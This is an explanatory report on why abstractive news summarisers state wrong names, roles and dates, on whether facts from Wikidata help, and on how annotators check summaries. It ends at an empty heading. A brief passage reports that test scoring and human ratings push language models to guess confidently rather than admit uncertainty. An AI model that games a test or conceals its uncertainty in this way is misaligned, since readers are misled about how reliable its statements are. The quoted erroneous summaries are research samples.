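# Factual errors in AI-written news summaries and the effect of adding knowledge-graph facts

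## Abstractive summaries, factual errors and knowledge graphs

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Much of the research on it uses news articles. A program that summarises the news in its own words can assign a politician to the wrong party or an election to the wrong year, and the incorrect sentence reads as smoothly as the rest. One proposed remedy is to give the program facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places, organisations and other things. A statement can be absent from an article and still be true, so judging this remedy requires careful definitions.

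### From article to summary

An extractive summariser picks passages, usually whole sentences, out of the source article and joins them. An abstractive summariser produces new wording, and can paraphrase or merge facts from different paragraphs. Extraction is easier and keeps most errors out because the text comes straight from the article, a protection that abstraction lacks. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, ran a basic abstractive system on a CNN story about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency. According to the resulting summary, Buhari's administration was confident that it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". CNN had reported that the administration was confident it could thwart criminals who were adding to the country's instability.

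That system had an encoder-decoder design, with two connected neural networks. The encoder processes the article one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The decoder then produces the summary one token at a time. At each step, the system uses a method called attention to give every token in the article a weight that depends on what the decoder has produced so far. The weights add up to one. To produce "beat" in "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", for instance, the system may put most of the weight on "victorious" and "win" in the article. It uses the weights to average the encoder's lists, combines the average with the decoder's current state, and computes a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary. The chosen word becomes the input for the next step.

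Training uses reference summaries written by people. At each position in a reference, the system assigns a probability P(w) to the correct next word w, and training adjusts the system to lower the average of −log P(w). This average measures how well the system predicts the wording of the reference, but not whether a statement is true.

A fixed vocabulary, 50,000 words in See and colleagues' main experiments, has no room for most surnames. Their improved system, the pointer-generator, can also copy words from the article. It computes

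P(w) = p · V(w) + (1 − p) · A(w)

where V(w) is the probability from the vocabulary, A(w) is the total attention on the places where w occurs in the article, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that the system sets afresh at each step. When p is near 0, the system copies. On the Buhari story this version got the president's name right, and See and colleagues called its output accurate. Yet the output had Buhari fighting corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria", whereas CNN had tied the northeast to violence and corruption to the country as a whole. Every word came from the article, and the combination was still wrong.

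From 2017 to 2022, developers trained each summariser specifically to summarise, using a large set of articles with matching summaries. At first they trained the models from scratch. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) recounts the later move to "fine-tuning" models that had already trained on raw text. Today's large language models are far bigger, learn from much broader material, and summarise on request without separate training on a news dataset.

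### Two news datasets

Most of the specialist systems were trained on one of two collections. One of these, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs articles from the two outlets with their bullet-point highlights, joined into a summary of several sentences. The version See and colleagues used has 287,226 pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. Its articles average 781 tokens and its summaries 56.

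The highlights stay close to the articles. A rule that takes the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. See and colleagues' best abstractive system scored 39.5. They also found that cutting each article off at 400 tokens could raise the score.

XSum, short for "extreme summarization", is a dataset meant to prevent models from summarizing well by copying from the article. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced it in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, using 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC articles often begin with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's journalist. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the reference summary and the remaining text as the source article. The articles average 431 words and the references 23.

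About 36% of the words in XSum reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figure is 83% for XSum and roughly 54% for the other two. A summary consisting of the first sentence of the remaining text scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1.

This construction can remove facts that the summary needs. Journalists write the opening sentence as part of the story and have no reason to repeat its contents further down, so a person's full name, party or the year of an event may appear only there. Once that sentence is removed, a system has to get such details from outside the article or do without them. A CNN/Daily Mail system can more often copy them from the article, so a method that helps on XSum by adding missing knowledge may do little on CNN/Daily Mail.

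### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A summary is faithful if the source article supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true in the world. Content that the article does not support is a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) set out the definitions that later work adopted. It does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the article, as hallucinations. It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the article, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add information the article does not contain.

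Their running example is a BBC story about Zac Goldsmith, a member of parliament whom the Conservative Party chose as its candidate for mayor of London. DW's *Housing crisis tops London's mayoral race* (2015) dates the choice to 2 October 2015. News Sniffer's log of the page's versions, *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, preserves the BBC's opening sentence, which began "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary. The source article starts with the next sentence, about "the Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", and mentions Goldsmith's name only later. It does not give the year of the election and says only that Boris Johnson, then mayor, would step down "next year".

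Maynez and colleagues compared the outputs of five systems on this text. In the pointer-generator's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor, though UKIP, the UK Independence Party, was a rival party. A system built on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although Khan was the Labour candidate and had never held the office. A fine-tuned GPT model generated "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election. Only one of the five, a Transformer system that started from the pre-trained model BERT, produced a summary that the article supported: "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election."

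| Wording in a summary | What the source article contains | Class | True in October 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nigel" Goldsmith | The first name Zac | Extrinsic | No |
| "UKIP leader" Goldsmith | Goldsmith's hope of reaching UKIP supporters | Intrinsic, by the definition | No |
| "Former London mayor" Sadiq Khan | Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival | Intrinsic | No |
| "Former London mayoral candidate" Zac Goldsmith | Goldsmith as the newly chosen candidate | Intrinsic | No |
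| Zac "Goldwin" | The surname Goldsmith | Extrinsic | No |
| The "2016" election | "Next year", with no date | Extrinsic | Yes |

Maynez and colleagues do not say which class of error "UKIP leader" belongs to. It looks like misused material, since the article mentions UKIP voters whom Goldsmith hoped to win over. "Nigel" does not appear in the article at all, so this one short phrase seems to contain both classes of error.

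The "2016" in the GPT output is unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues describe a similar case from human writing, in which an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and a journalist writes "President Obama" in the summary. By their definition, this is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true. Estimates of how many hallucinations are true range from under a tenth of the extrinsic ones in Maynez and colleagues' study to more than half of the unsupported names in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021).

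Researchers also disagree about whether a summary should contain such additions. Maynez and colleagues, who found no consensus in 2020, argued for allowing them if they are true and improve the summary. They pointed out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game that a bare account of the match lacks. The argument against additions is that readers usually assume a summary reports what the article says, and cannot tell which details came from elsewhere.

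A summary can also be faithful but false if the article itself is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that says Google was founded in 2001. A system that answers "1998" is correct but unfaithful to the text. A summary that repeated "2001" would pass every check against the article because it would be faithful to it.

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses "intrinsic" only for statements that contradict the source and "extrinsic" for unsupported additions. The Goldsmith article doesn't rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic under the 2020 definition but arguably extrinsic under the newer one. *The Map of Misbelief* differs further, using "extrinsic" for failures of what a model learned in training. Percentages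 for "intrinsic" errors from different years therefore can't be safely compared without checking how each study defined the term. The 2020 definitions are more useful for work on added facts because they separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in handling the source text.

### Knowledge graphs and Wikidata

A knowledge graph stores knowledge as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the graph as a set of entities E, a set of relations R, and a set of triples (e₁, r, e₂), in which r links e₁ to e₂. The triples form a graph rather than just a list because the links lead from one entity to others.

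Wikidata is an open knowledge graph that anyone can edit. It is one of the Wikimedia projects, which include Wikipedia, and went online in October 2012. Every entity has an identifier that begins with Q, and every relation has one that begins with P. The identifiers are necessary because names are ambiguous. For example, Wikidata has separate "Elvis Presley" entries for the singer and his first album. Before a program can use the database, it has to match each name in an article to the right entry, a step called entity linking.

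Sadiq Khan is Q334155. OpenSanctions, a database of politicians and people under sanctions, reproduces much of the entry, which includes these triples:

- (Sadiq Khan, place of birth, Tooting)
- (Sadiq Khan, member of political party, Labour Party)
- (Sadiq Khan, position held, Mayor of London)

Wikidata's editors can add details such as a source or a date to a statement, and the entry gives 2016 as the start of Khan's term as mayor. A bare triple has no place for that date, which can be a serious loss for news when the fact, unlike a birthplace, can change. Khan has been mayor since 9 May 2016, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Sadiq Khan* page, so the third triple is correct today but was false when the BBC published the Goldsmith story. A system that used it to correct "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" in a summary of that story could produce "London mayor Sadiq Khan", which would also be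 wrong.

By October 2026 Wikidata held more than 123 million entries. Counts of its triples for 2025 range from "more than 10 billion" (Zhou and colleagues) to about 16 billion. It has around 24,000 volunteers a month, according to *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), an announcement by Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software. The announcement introduced a search service that lets AI developers draw on Wikidata directly and promoted it as a way to reduce incorrect answers, but included no measurements.

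### Closer to the article or closer to the world

Any such measurement needs a standard of truth. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning until researchers specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the system can access, and which source prevails when two conflict. The usual standard is the article alone for summaries, and real-world facts for questions without a source text.

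A summariser that uses Wikidata can be judged on faithfulness to the article or accuracy about the world, and the two sometimes conflict. Changing "Nigel Goldsmith" to "Zac Goldsmith" improves both. Adding "2016" gives the reader another true fact but makes the summary less faithful. If the article gives Google's founding year as 2001, changing it to 1998 corrects a factual error but contradicts the article. An evaluation that compares summaries only with their articles would penalise the change to 1998 and give no credit for adding 2016. An evaluation against the world would credit both, but it requires someone to look the facts up, and it can reward a summary for accurate details that the journalist never reported.

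## How a summariser comes to name the wrong person, role or date

### What training rewards

Training pushes a summariser to predict the reference. For each article, it lowers the sum

loss = −Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens, article)

over all the tokens of the reference. No term depends on whether the article supports what the reference states, so if journalists regularly add a certain kind of detail, the model lowers its loss by adding it too.

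Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set contains 1,000 court reports. In 600 of them the reference starts "A man aged" and then gives a number, and in the other 400 it starts "A man has". The articles never give the age, because the journalist mentioned it only in the opening sentence that became the reference. After "A man", the model minimises its average loss by matching these frequencies, with a probability of 0.6 for "aged" and 0.4 for "has". That loss is about 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that gave "aged" a probability of 0.01 would rarely invent an age, but its average loss at this point would be about 2.77, roughly four times as high.

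Now the trained model summarises a new report that also omits the age. If it always picks the most likely next token, it writes "aged" and then has to add a number. If 25 is the most common age, at 5%, the summary says "aged 25", which is wrong 19 times out of 20. The full phrase had a probability of only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, but the model chose "aged" before it had to choose a number. Beam search, which See and colleagues used, keeps several partial summaries and compares their total probabilities. This avoids some of these errors, but it still ranks candidates by probability rather than by how well the article supports them.

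Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, found the same problem in Gigaword, a large collection of real headlines. In one example, the text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds that businesses can get it "Thursday", though the text names no day. They point out that a model that gives "Thursday" a high probability here must also invent dates in other headlines. But training heavily penalises a model that gives such headlines a very low probability, because the loss on a reference headline grows towards infinity as its probability approaches zero.

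This cause tends to produce wrong days, years and ages, but also wrong full names and political parties.

### Training without the unsupported references

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested whether removing unsupported references from the training data makes a model invent fewer details. They used a program to find the names in every reference, then looked for each name in the article. If a name had no match, they deleted the sentence that contained it. XSum references have only one sentence, so in that dataset they dropped the whole article-reference pair, which shrank the training set from 203,540 pairs to 135,155.

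They then fine-tuned BART, a model pre-trained to reconstruct damaged text, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. They measured entity precision, the percentage of names in the generated summaries that have a match in the article. On XSum, filtering raised entity precision from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell only slightly, from 45.6 to 45.4. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the filter removed very little, precision rose only from 99.4% to 99.9%.

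This is good evidence that the references cause much of the problem. The filtered model was trained on a third less data, which would normally make it worse. In one example, the original model placed a police force in Pembrokeshire, which the article did not mention, and the filtered model placed it in Powys.

The experiment covers only some kinds of error. Nan and colleagues ignored dates, times and numbers because the same date can be written in many ways, so their result does not show that filtering prevents wrong dates. They also did not address false relations between names that do occur in the article. They accepted partial matches, so the wrong name "Nigel Goldsmith" would count as supported by the article about Zac Goldsmith. And they tested only on articles whose references passed the same filter, so the experiment does not show how the model performs when a good summary needs a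 name from outside the article.

Nan and colleagues also trained a version that first lists the important names and then writes the summary. With filtering, this raised precision on XSum to 99.0%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 43.4.

Kang and Hashimoto used the training loss to find bad reference headlines. Headlines that needed facts missing from the article, 35% of the 300 they checked, had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. They first trained a model on all the examples, then continued training without those that had the highest losses. Crowd workers rated how much of each generated headline's information the article contained. The average was 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines, many of which add facts. But the new system also picked its headlines from the most probable tenth of its candidates, so the improvement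 can't all be attributed to the change in training.

Loss truncation depends on invented details having a higher loss, which is not always the case. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) applied it to a BART model already trained on XSum. Clean and faulty examples had almost the same loss, and many hallucinations remained. A model that has learned to expect added details gives them a low loss, which may explain this result.

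### Familiar words and familiar associations

When a decoder makes poor use of the article, it writes whatever its training makes likely. See and colleagues' basic system often replaced uncommon words with more common ones in this way. Its summary of a story about Francis Saili, a New Zealand rugby international, mentioned a "dutch international". Its summary of a review of the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* named Mariah Carey as a cast member instead of Cecily Strong. In summarising a story about attacks in Egypt, it turned a reshuffle of military posts into a United Nations peacekeeping force in northern Sinai, probably because the training articles often mentioned the two together.

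In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) isolate the effect of such associations. They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality, and replaced the name with one from another country. One paragraph describes Antoine Richard as a former athlete from France. When they changed the name to Naoki Tsukahara, a BART model fine-tuned on XSum wrote that the athlete was "born in Tokyo, Japan". Nothing else in the paragraph had changed, so the name must have caused the error.

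Ladhak and colleagues counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the nationality stated in the text. For BART this happened in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. PEGASUS, another pre-trained model, copies longer stretches of the article, and its rate for Asian names was 4.6%.

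They also tested the models before any training on summaries, by having them complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of ...". The more reliably a model matched people's names to a country, the more errors its summaries contained for that country, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, so the models had not simply memorised famous people.

How developers fine-tune a model affects how often the association appears in its summaries. Training only a small set of added parameters, instead of all of BART, cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Fine-tuning on CNN/Daily Mail also reduced it, but neither change altered which nationalities were most affected. *AdvSumm* (2025) later used adversarial training to lower the rates for Asian nationalities, although rates rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

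### What copying fixes and what it leaves

The pointer-generator can copy words from the article, which directly helps with rare names. In a summary of a tennis report, the basic system wrote that Andy Murray beat Bedene, whom the article mentions for another reason. The pointer-generator correctly named Dominic Thiem as the opponent. It also gave Saili's correct nationality and avoided the basic system's error of putting Mariah Carey in the comedy show.

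A summariser can still combine copied words wrongly, as in the Buhari summary, because the attention weights don't record who holds which office or who did what to whom. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (2019) gives an example of a pointer-generator summary in which a dog created a Facebook page, because a pronoun was no longer linked to the right person. Such errors tend to give someone the wrong role or attribute a real act to the wrong person.

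Maynez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared four systems on XSum. The pointer-generator had the fewest summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, 63.3%, but the most with intrinsic ones, 19.9%. The other systems' intrinsic rates ranged from 16.9% to 19.1%, and the differences between systems were not statistically significant. Copying therefore reduced invented material somewhat but did not measurably improve how the system handled what was in the article.

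Errors can also grow because training differs from use. During training, the decoder receives the previous word of the reference summary at each step, but in use it receives the previous word of its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. See and colleagues found a related gap in their system. By the end of training, it gave generation from the vocabulary an average weight of 0.53, but on new articles it gave only 0.17. It copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human references.

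### Missing text and outdated knowledge

Sometimes the article contains the right fact, but truncation removes it before the text reaches the model. See and colleagues cut articles to 400 tokens, roughly 20 sentences, which usually keeps the main events because news stories put them first. Background details often come later. The BBC's Goldsmith article, for example, gave the candidate's year of birth in a biographical note well down the page. If the cut removes such a note, the model may generate an age or full name with no basis in the text it received. See and colleagues did not count the factual errors that truncation caused. Current language models accept much longer texts, so truncation matters less than it did.

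A model can also receive the right fact and still give an old one because of an outdated association from its training text. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 CNN story that begins with "President Joe Biden". PEGASUS gave him the wrong role in its summary, "Vice President Joe Biden", which had been correct when its training text was written. In summarising a 2020 BBC story about Boris Johnson and the coronavirus, it named the wrong person as prime minister, "Prime Minister David Cameron".

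To measure this, Cheang and colleagues searched Wikidata for political offices whose holders changed after 2019 and collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 that involved those offices. They used Wikidata only to choose the articles, not to improve the summaries. They checked 150 articles from each outlet by hand. The rates below are for articles chosen to conflict with the models' knowledge, so they are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary news.

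| System | BBC: any hallucination | BBC: outdated | CNN: any hallucination | CNN: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 61.1% | 39.8% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 41.7% | 25.0% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| PEGASUS with ENT | 61.1% | 44.4% | 40.9% | 3.9% |

CLIFF, which trains a model to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, helped on the BBC articles but hurt on the CNN articles. ENT, which copies names from the article, did not reduce outdated content on either set. Cheang and colleagues suspect this is because ENT copies only what a name recogniser finds, and the recogniser misses phrases such as "the prime minister".

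Pre-training explains only part of the outdated content. A Transformer trained only on XSum, with no pre-training, still produced outdated content in 33.3% of its BBC summaries. XSum's articles end in 2017, and its reference summaries often contain names that are not in the article, so the model could learn from them to associate "Prime Minister" with "David Cameron". Pre-training added about 6.5 percentage points on the BBC articles and nothing on CNN's. This fits the finding by Nan and colleagues that reference summaries that go beyond the article teach a model to rely on associations, including outdated ones.

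### Why a guess reads like a fact

The system prints the token it chose, but not the token's probability. In the court example, "25" had a probability of 5% after "aged", but it would look the same at 99%. The reference summaries also give the system no examples of how to express doubt, because a journalist who knows a man's age has no reason to write "perhaps 25".

Large language models can express doubt, but their training often discourages it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers trace such answers to two stages of training.

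In the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. They treat the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least twice the classifier's error rate, apart from small corrections. Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern and there are 364 wrong answers for each person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This matters for a summariser when the article leaves out the date, and error-free training text would not prevent every invented date.

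The second stage tunes the model to be useful, and developers judge progress largely by tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, compared with 0 for "I don't know". The guess has to be specific to earn the point, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Human ratings can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on those ratings learn to sound confident.

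Models can still avoid errors despite these incentives. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state anything false, and they propose changing how the main tests score uncertainty. A summariser has a simpler option than a quiz-taker, because it can usually leave out a detail it is unsure of.

### Large language models with the article in front of them

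Large language models no longer need thousands of XSum references to learn to summarise, which removes one source of error. But they still have to rely on the article over what they learned earlier. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (November 2026) describes models that make claims the supplied text doesn't support, or even ones it contradicts.

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) tested 23 models on articles paired with two summaries, one consistent with the article and one not, and compared how strongly each model favoured them. On XSum, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM favoured the consistent summary 72.4% of the time. T0 and FLAN-T5, whose training had included XSum, did worse than the models that had never trained on it. On CNN/Daily Mail, where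 the inconsistent summaries consisted of sentences copied word for word from the article, BLOOM favoured the consistent one only 9.6% of the time. A copied sentence can mislead once it loses its context, for example if "he" now seems to refer to someone else. The models, which are now several generations old, favoured copied wording whether or not it was consistent.

Researchers have more recently studied the models' internal workings. A Transformer contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the knowledge from training. Some attention heads copy material from the supplied text. The output depends on both the copied material and the stored knowledge, and the stored knowledge can override the text when the two conflict.

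*ParamMute* (2025) compared faithful and unfaithful outputs and found that certain feed-forward layers were more active when a model departed from the text it was given. Suppressing those layers made unfaithful outputs less likely, which indicates that the layers help cause them and are not just correlated with them.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trained a model to copy from the text it was given, and the model then relied more on that text. Its internal representation of the text barely changed, while its representation of stored knowledge changed considerably. The training therefore seems to have worked by weakening the influence of stored knowledge, not by improving the model's understanding of the text. Neither experiment was specifically about news summaries, but "Vice President Joe Biden" looks like the same kind of conflict between the text and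 stored knowledge.

A model can make errors even when it has the right knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents tests in which models followed a misleading shortcut even though separate questions showed they had the relevant facts. It also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on new facts could make a model less accurate about facts it had already learned.

A summariser given facts from Wikidata receives them and the article as one long sequence of tokens. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) points out that nothing explicitly marks where a token came from or what role it plays. The model has to find the relevant facts through attention alone, which makes it harder to use knowledge-graph triples and more likely that the model will rely on associations learned in training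 instead.

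## Checking summaries by hand

The most direct way to find false statements in summaries, whatever their cause, is to have people compare each summary with its article. Researchers also use the results to test automatic scores.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Take the GPT system's summary of the Goldsmith story, in which "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" was bidding to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. A checker first splits the sentence into claims that can be true or false separately:

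- There is an MP called Zac Goldwin.
- He is a Conservative.
- He wanted to be Labour's candidate.
- The election was in 2016.

The checker then looks for each claim in the article, allowing for paraphrase and reasonable inference. The article calls Goldsmith the favourite for the "Tory nomination", which supports "Conservative" once the checker works out that "Goldwin" means Goldsmith. The article also contradicts the claim about Labour. It mentions neither the name Goldwin nor the year 2016, so the checker searches elsewhere, finds no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, and confirms that the election was in 2016.

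Ages and offices change, so the checker has to judge them as of the day the article appeared. The BBC's article gives Goldsmith's birth year as 1975, which means he was 39 or 40 when it came out in October 2015. A checker who relied on a profile written in 2026 would find an age about eleven years higher and reject a correct summary.

The same applies to job titles. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* discusses a story about the migrant crisis that refers only to "Mr Juncker". A BART summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", and the researchers classed the added title as true. When they published this in 2021, Ursula von der Leyen had held the office for more than a year, but the title was correct at the date of the story, which is the date that matters to a reader.

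Some sentences make too little sense to check. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found that crowd workers could not agree on whether a sentence like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" was faithful. They therefore asked five people whether each sentence was meaningful, and checked its faithfulness only if at least four said yes. When workers judged a sentence unfaithful, they also recorded whether it contradicted the article or added content that wasn't there. One system wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth.

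### Five hundred BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues did this kind of check on 500 articles drawn at random from XSum's test set. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four systems plus the BBC's own opening sentence, for a total of 2,500 article-summary pairs. The systems were the pointer-generator, a convolutional network called TConvS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch (TranS2S) and a Transformer that started from BERT (BertS2S). These systems are now several generations old, so journalists' audits of current AI assistants are a better guide to today's error rates.

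The annotators were fluent in English and trained for the task through two pilot studies. Three of them read each article and its summary and marked every stretch of the summary that the article did not support, labelling it intrinsic or extrinsic. They had strict instructions to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

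They then took the 1,869 system summaries in which annotators had marked a hallucination and had three people judge whether each was true. These annotators could consult the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. They marked a summary false if it contradicted the article, and true only if they found support for everything in it. The researchers left out the BBC's sentences because they presumed these were true.

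| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| BBC reference | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% | Not checked |

All the percentages are shares of 500 summaries, and one summary can contain both kinds of hallucination. The systems had learned to add details from outside the article about as often as the BBC's journalists did, as one would expect from how XSum was built. But the journalists had far fewer intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the article's own information, and the difference was statistically significant for each of the four systems.

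They were also much worse at adding true details. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of hallucinations from BertS2S, the best of the four systems, were erroneous. Their full results give a slightly lower figure of about 89%, since 73.1% of its summaries were hallucinated and 7.8% of all its summaries were hallucinated but true. Across the four systems, about 93% of hallucinated summaries were not true.

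The design makes these shares higher than they would be if annotators had judged each detail separately. A single false detail made the whole summary count as false. The study left out the GPT system because of its poor ROUGE scores, but its summary would have counted as false because of "Zac Goldwin", even though "2016" was correct. A hallucinated summary also counted as true only if all three annotators said so, so one with two votes was grouped with those that had none.

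The annotators' marks are too broad to show how many names, roles or dates were wrong. The marked passages averaged 8.5 words in the pointer-generator's summaries and 6.1 in BertS2S's. When a summary missed the point of the article, annotators often marked the whole summary, including names that the article supported.

### Judging one name at a time

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* gives a finer measure by labelling each name, date and number in a summary separately. It covers 800 summaries that BART produced from XSum articles, with 2,838 such items in total. The articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were missing from the articles but true, and 421 were missing and not shown to be true. The remaining 55 misused something in the article. For example, one summary placed a power station in Swansea, which was the home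 town of a man in the story.

By this count, 51% of the details that came from outside the article were true. This is compatible with the 11% for BertS2S because the two studies measured different things. If each unsupported detail had a 51% chance of being true, independently of the others, a summary with two of them would be entirely true only 26% of the time. BART is also a stronger model than BertS2S, so its unsupported details may have been true more often. Neither study can separate the effect of the model from that of the counting method.

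Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, whose training method appeared earlier among the attempts to reduce outdated content, wrote unusually explicit instructions for marking errors. Their annotators followed these steps:

1. Read the article and the summary.
2. Find any words in the summary that the article contradicts or does not contain.
3. Mark them as an intrinsic error if they distort something in the article.
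4. Otherwise, search Wikipedia for the information.
5. Mark them as "world knowledge" if Wikipedia confirms them and as an extrinsic error if it does not.

One example in the instructions concerns Khalil Dale, an aid worker abducted in the city of Quetta and later killed by his kidnappers. The summary says that "Islamist militants" killed him "in Pakistan". Wikipedia confirms that Quetta is in Pakistan, so "Pakistan" counts as world knowledge. The annotators had to mark "Islamist militants" as an extrinsic error, because neither the article nor Wikipedia supported it. In another example, a summary says that a school "was named after" the Islamic State group. The school took its name from the Isis, a stretch of the Thames in Oxford, so this is an intrinsic error.

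Two experienced annotators applied the instructions to 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS, half of them of XSum articles and half of CNN/Daily Mail articles. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's had at least one extrinsic error. Those figures exclude additions that Wikipedia confirmed, so they are not comparable with the 64.1% for BertS2S, which includes true additions.

Wikipedia is convenient for checking summaries because two checkers who consult it will usually find the same thing. But it works best for well-known people, places and offices. This could favour a summariser that draws on Wikidata, whose entries cover much the same subjects. Such a system would tend to add facts that checkers can confirm on Wikipedia, while a true detail about a private person would still count as an error.

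### What a reader can infer

A checker also has to decide how much a reader may infer from the article. "Pakistan" in the Dale summary could count as supported, because many readers know that Quetta is in Pakistan. Maynez and colleagues did not count anything a reader could infer as hallucination, but they could not specify in advance what every reader would know.

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, studied hallucinated names and numbers in summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. They called a name or number "out-of-document" if it appeared in the summary but not, in any form, in the article. They accepted such an entity if a reader could infer it, as "USA" follows from "New York". They counted it as a hallucination if a reader would need more specific knowledge, even if a search might show that it was true.

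BART produced 77 summaries of each article, and the one with the highest ROUGE score was kept. The manual check used 50 of these summaries, each with at least one entity that had an exact match in the article and one that didn't. Three annotators examined 290 entities, half with an exact match and half without. Many of the unmatched entities were variants of something in the article, such as a date in another format, which left 20.3% of the 290 actually missing from the article. The annotators could infer 29% of these missing entities and classed the other 71% as hallucinations.

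Annotators judged that the summary correctly used 88% of the missing entities they could infer, compared with 90% of the entities that appeared in the article. These results support treating a missing name as a warning sign on CNN/Daily Mail, although the 71% of missing names that annotators could not infer include some that are true.

The missing 20.3% is only about 59 entities, of which the annotators could infer 17. Even if those 59 were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the inferable share would run from about 19% to 41%. Akani and colleagues also chose summaries that contained entities without an exact match, so the 20.3% is not an estimate of how common missing entities are in ordinary BART output.

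### Sorting errors by type

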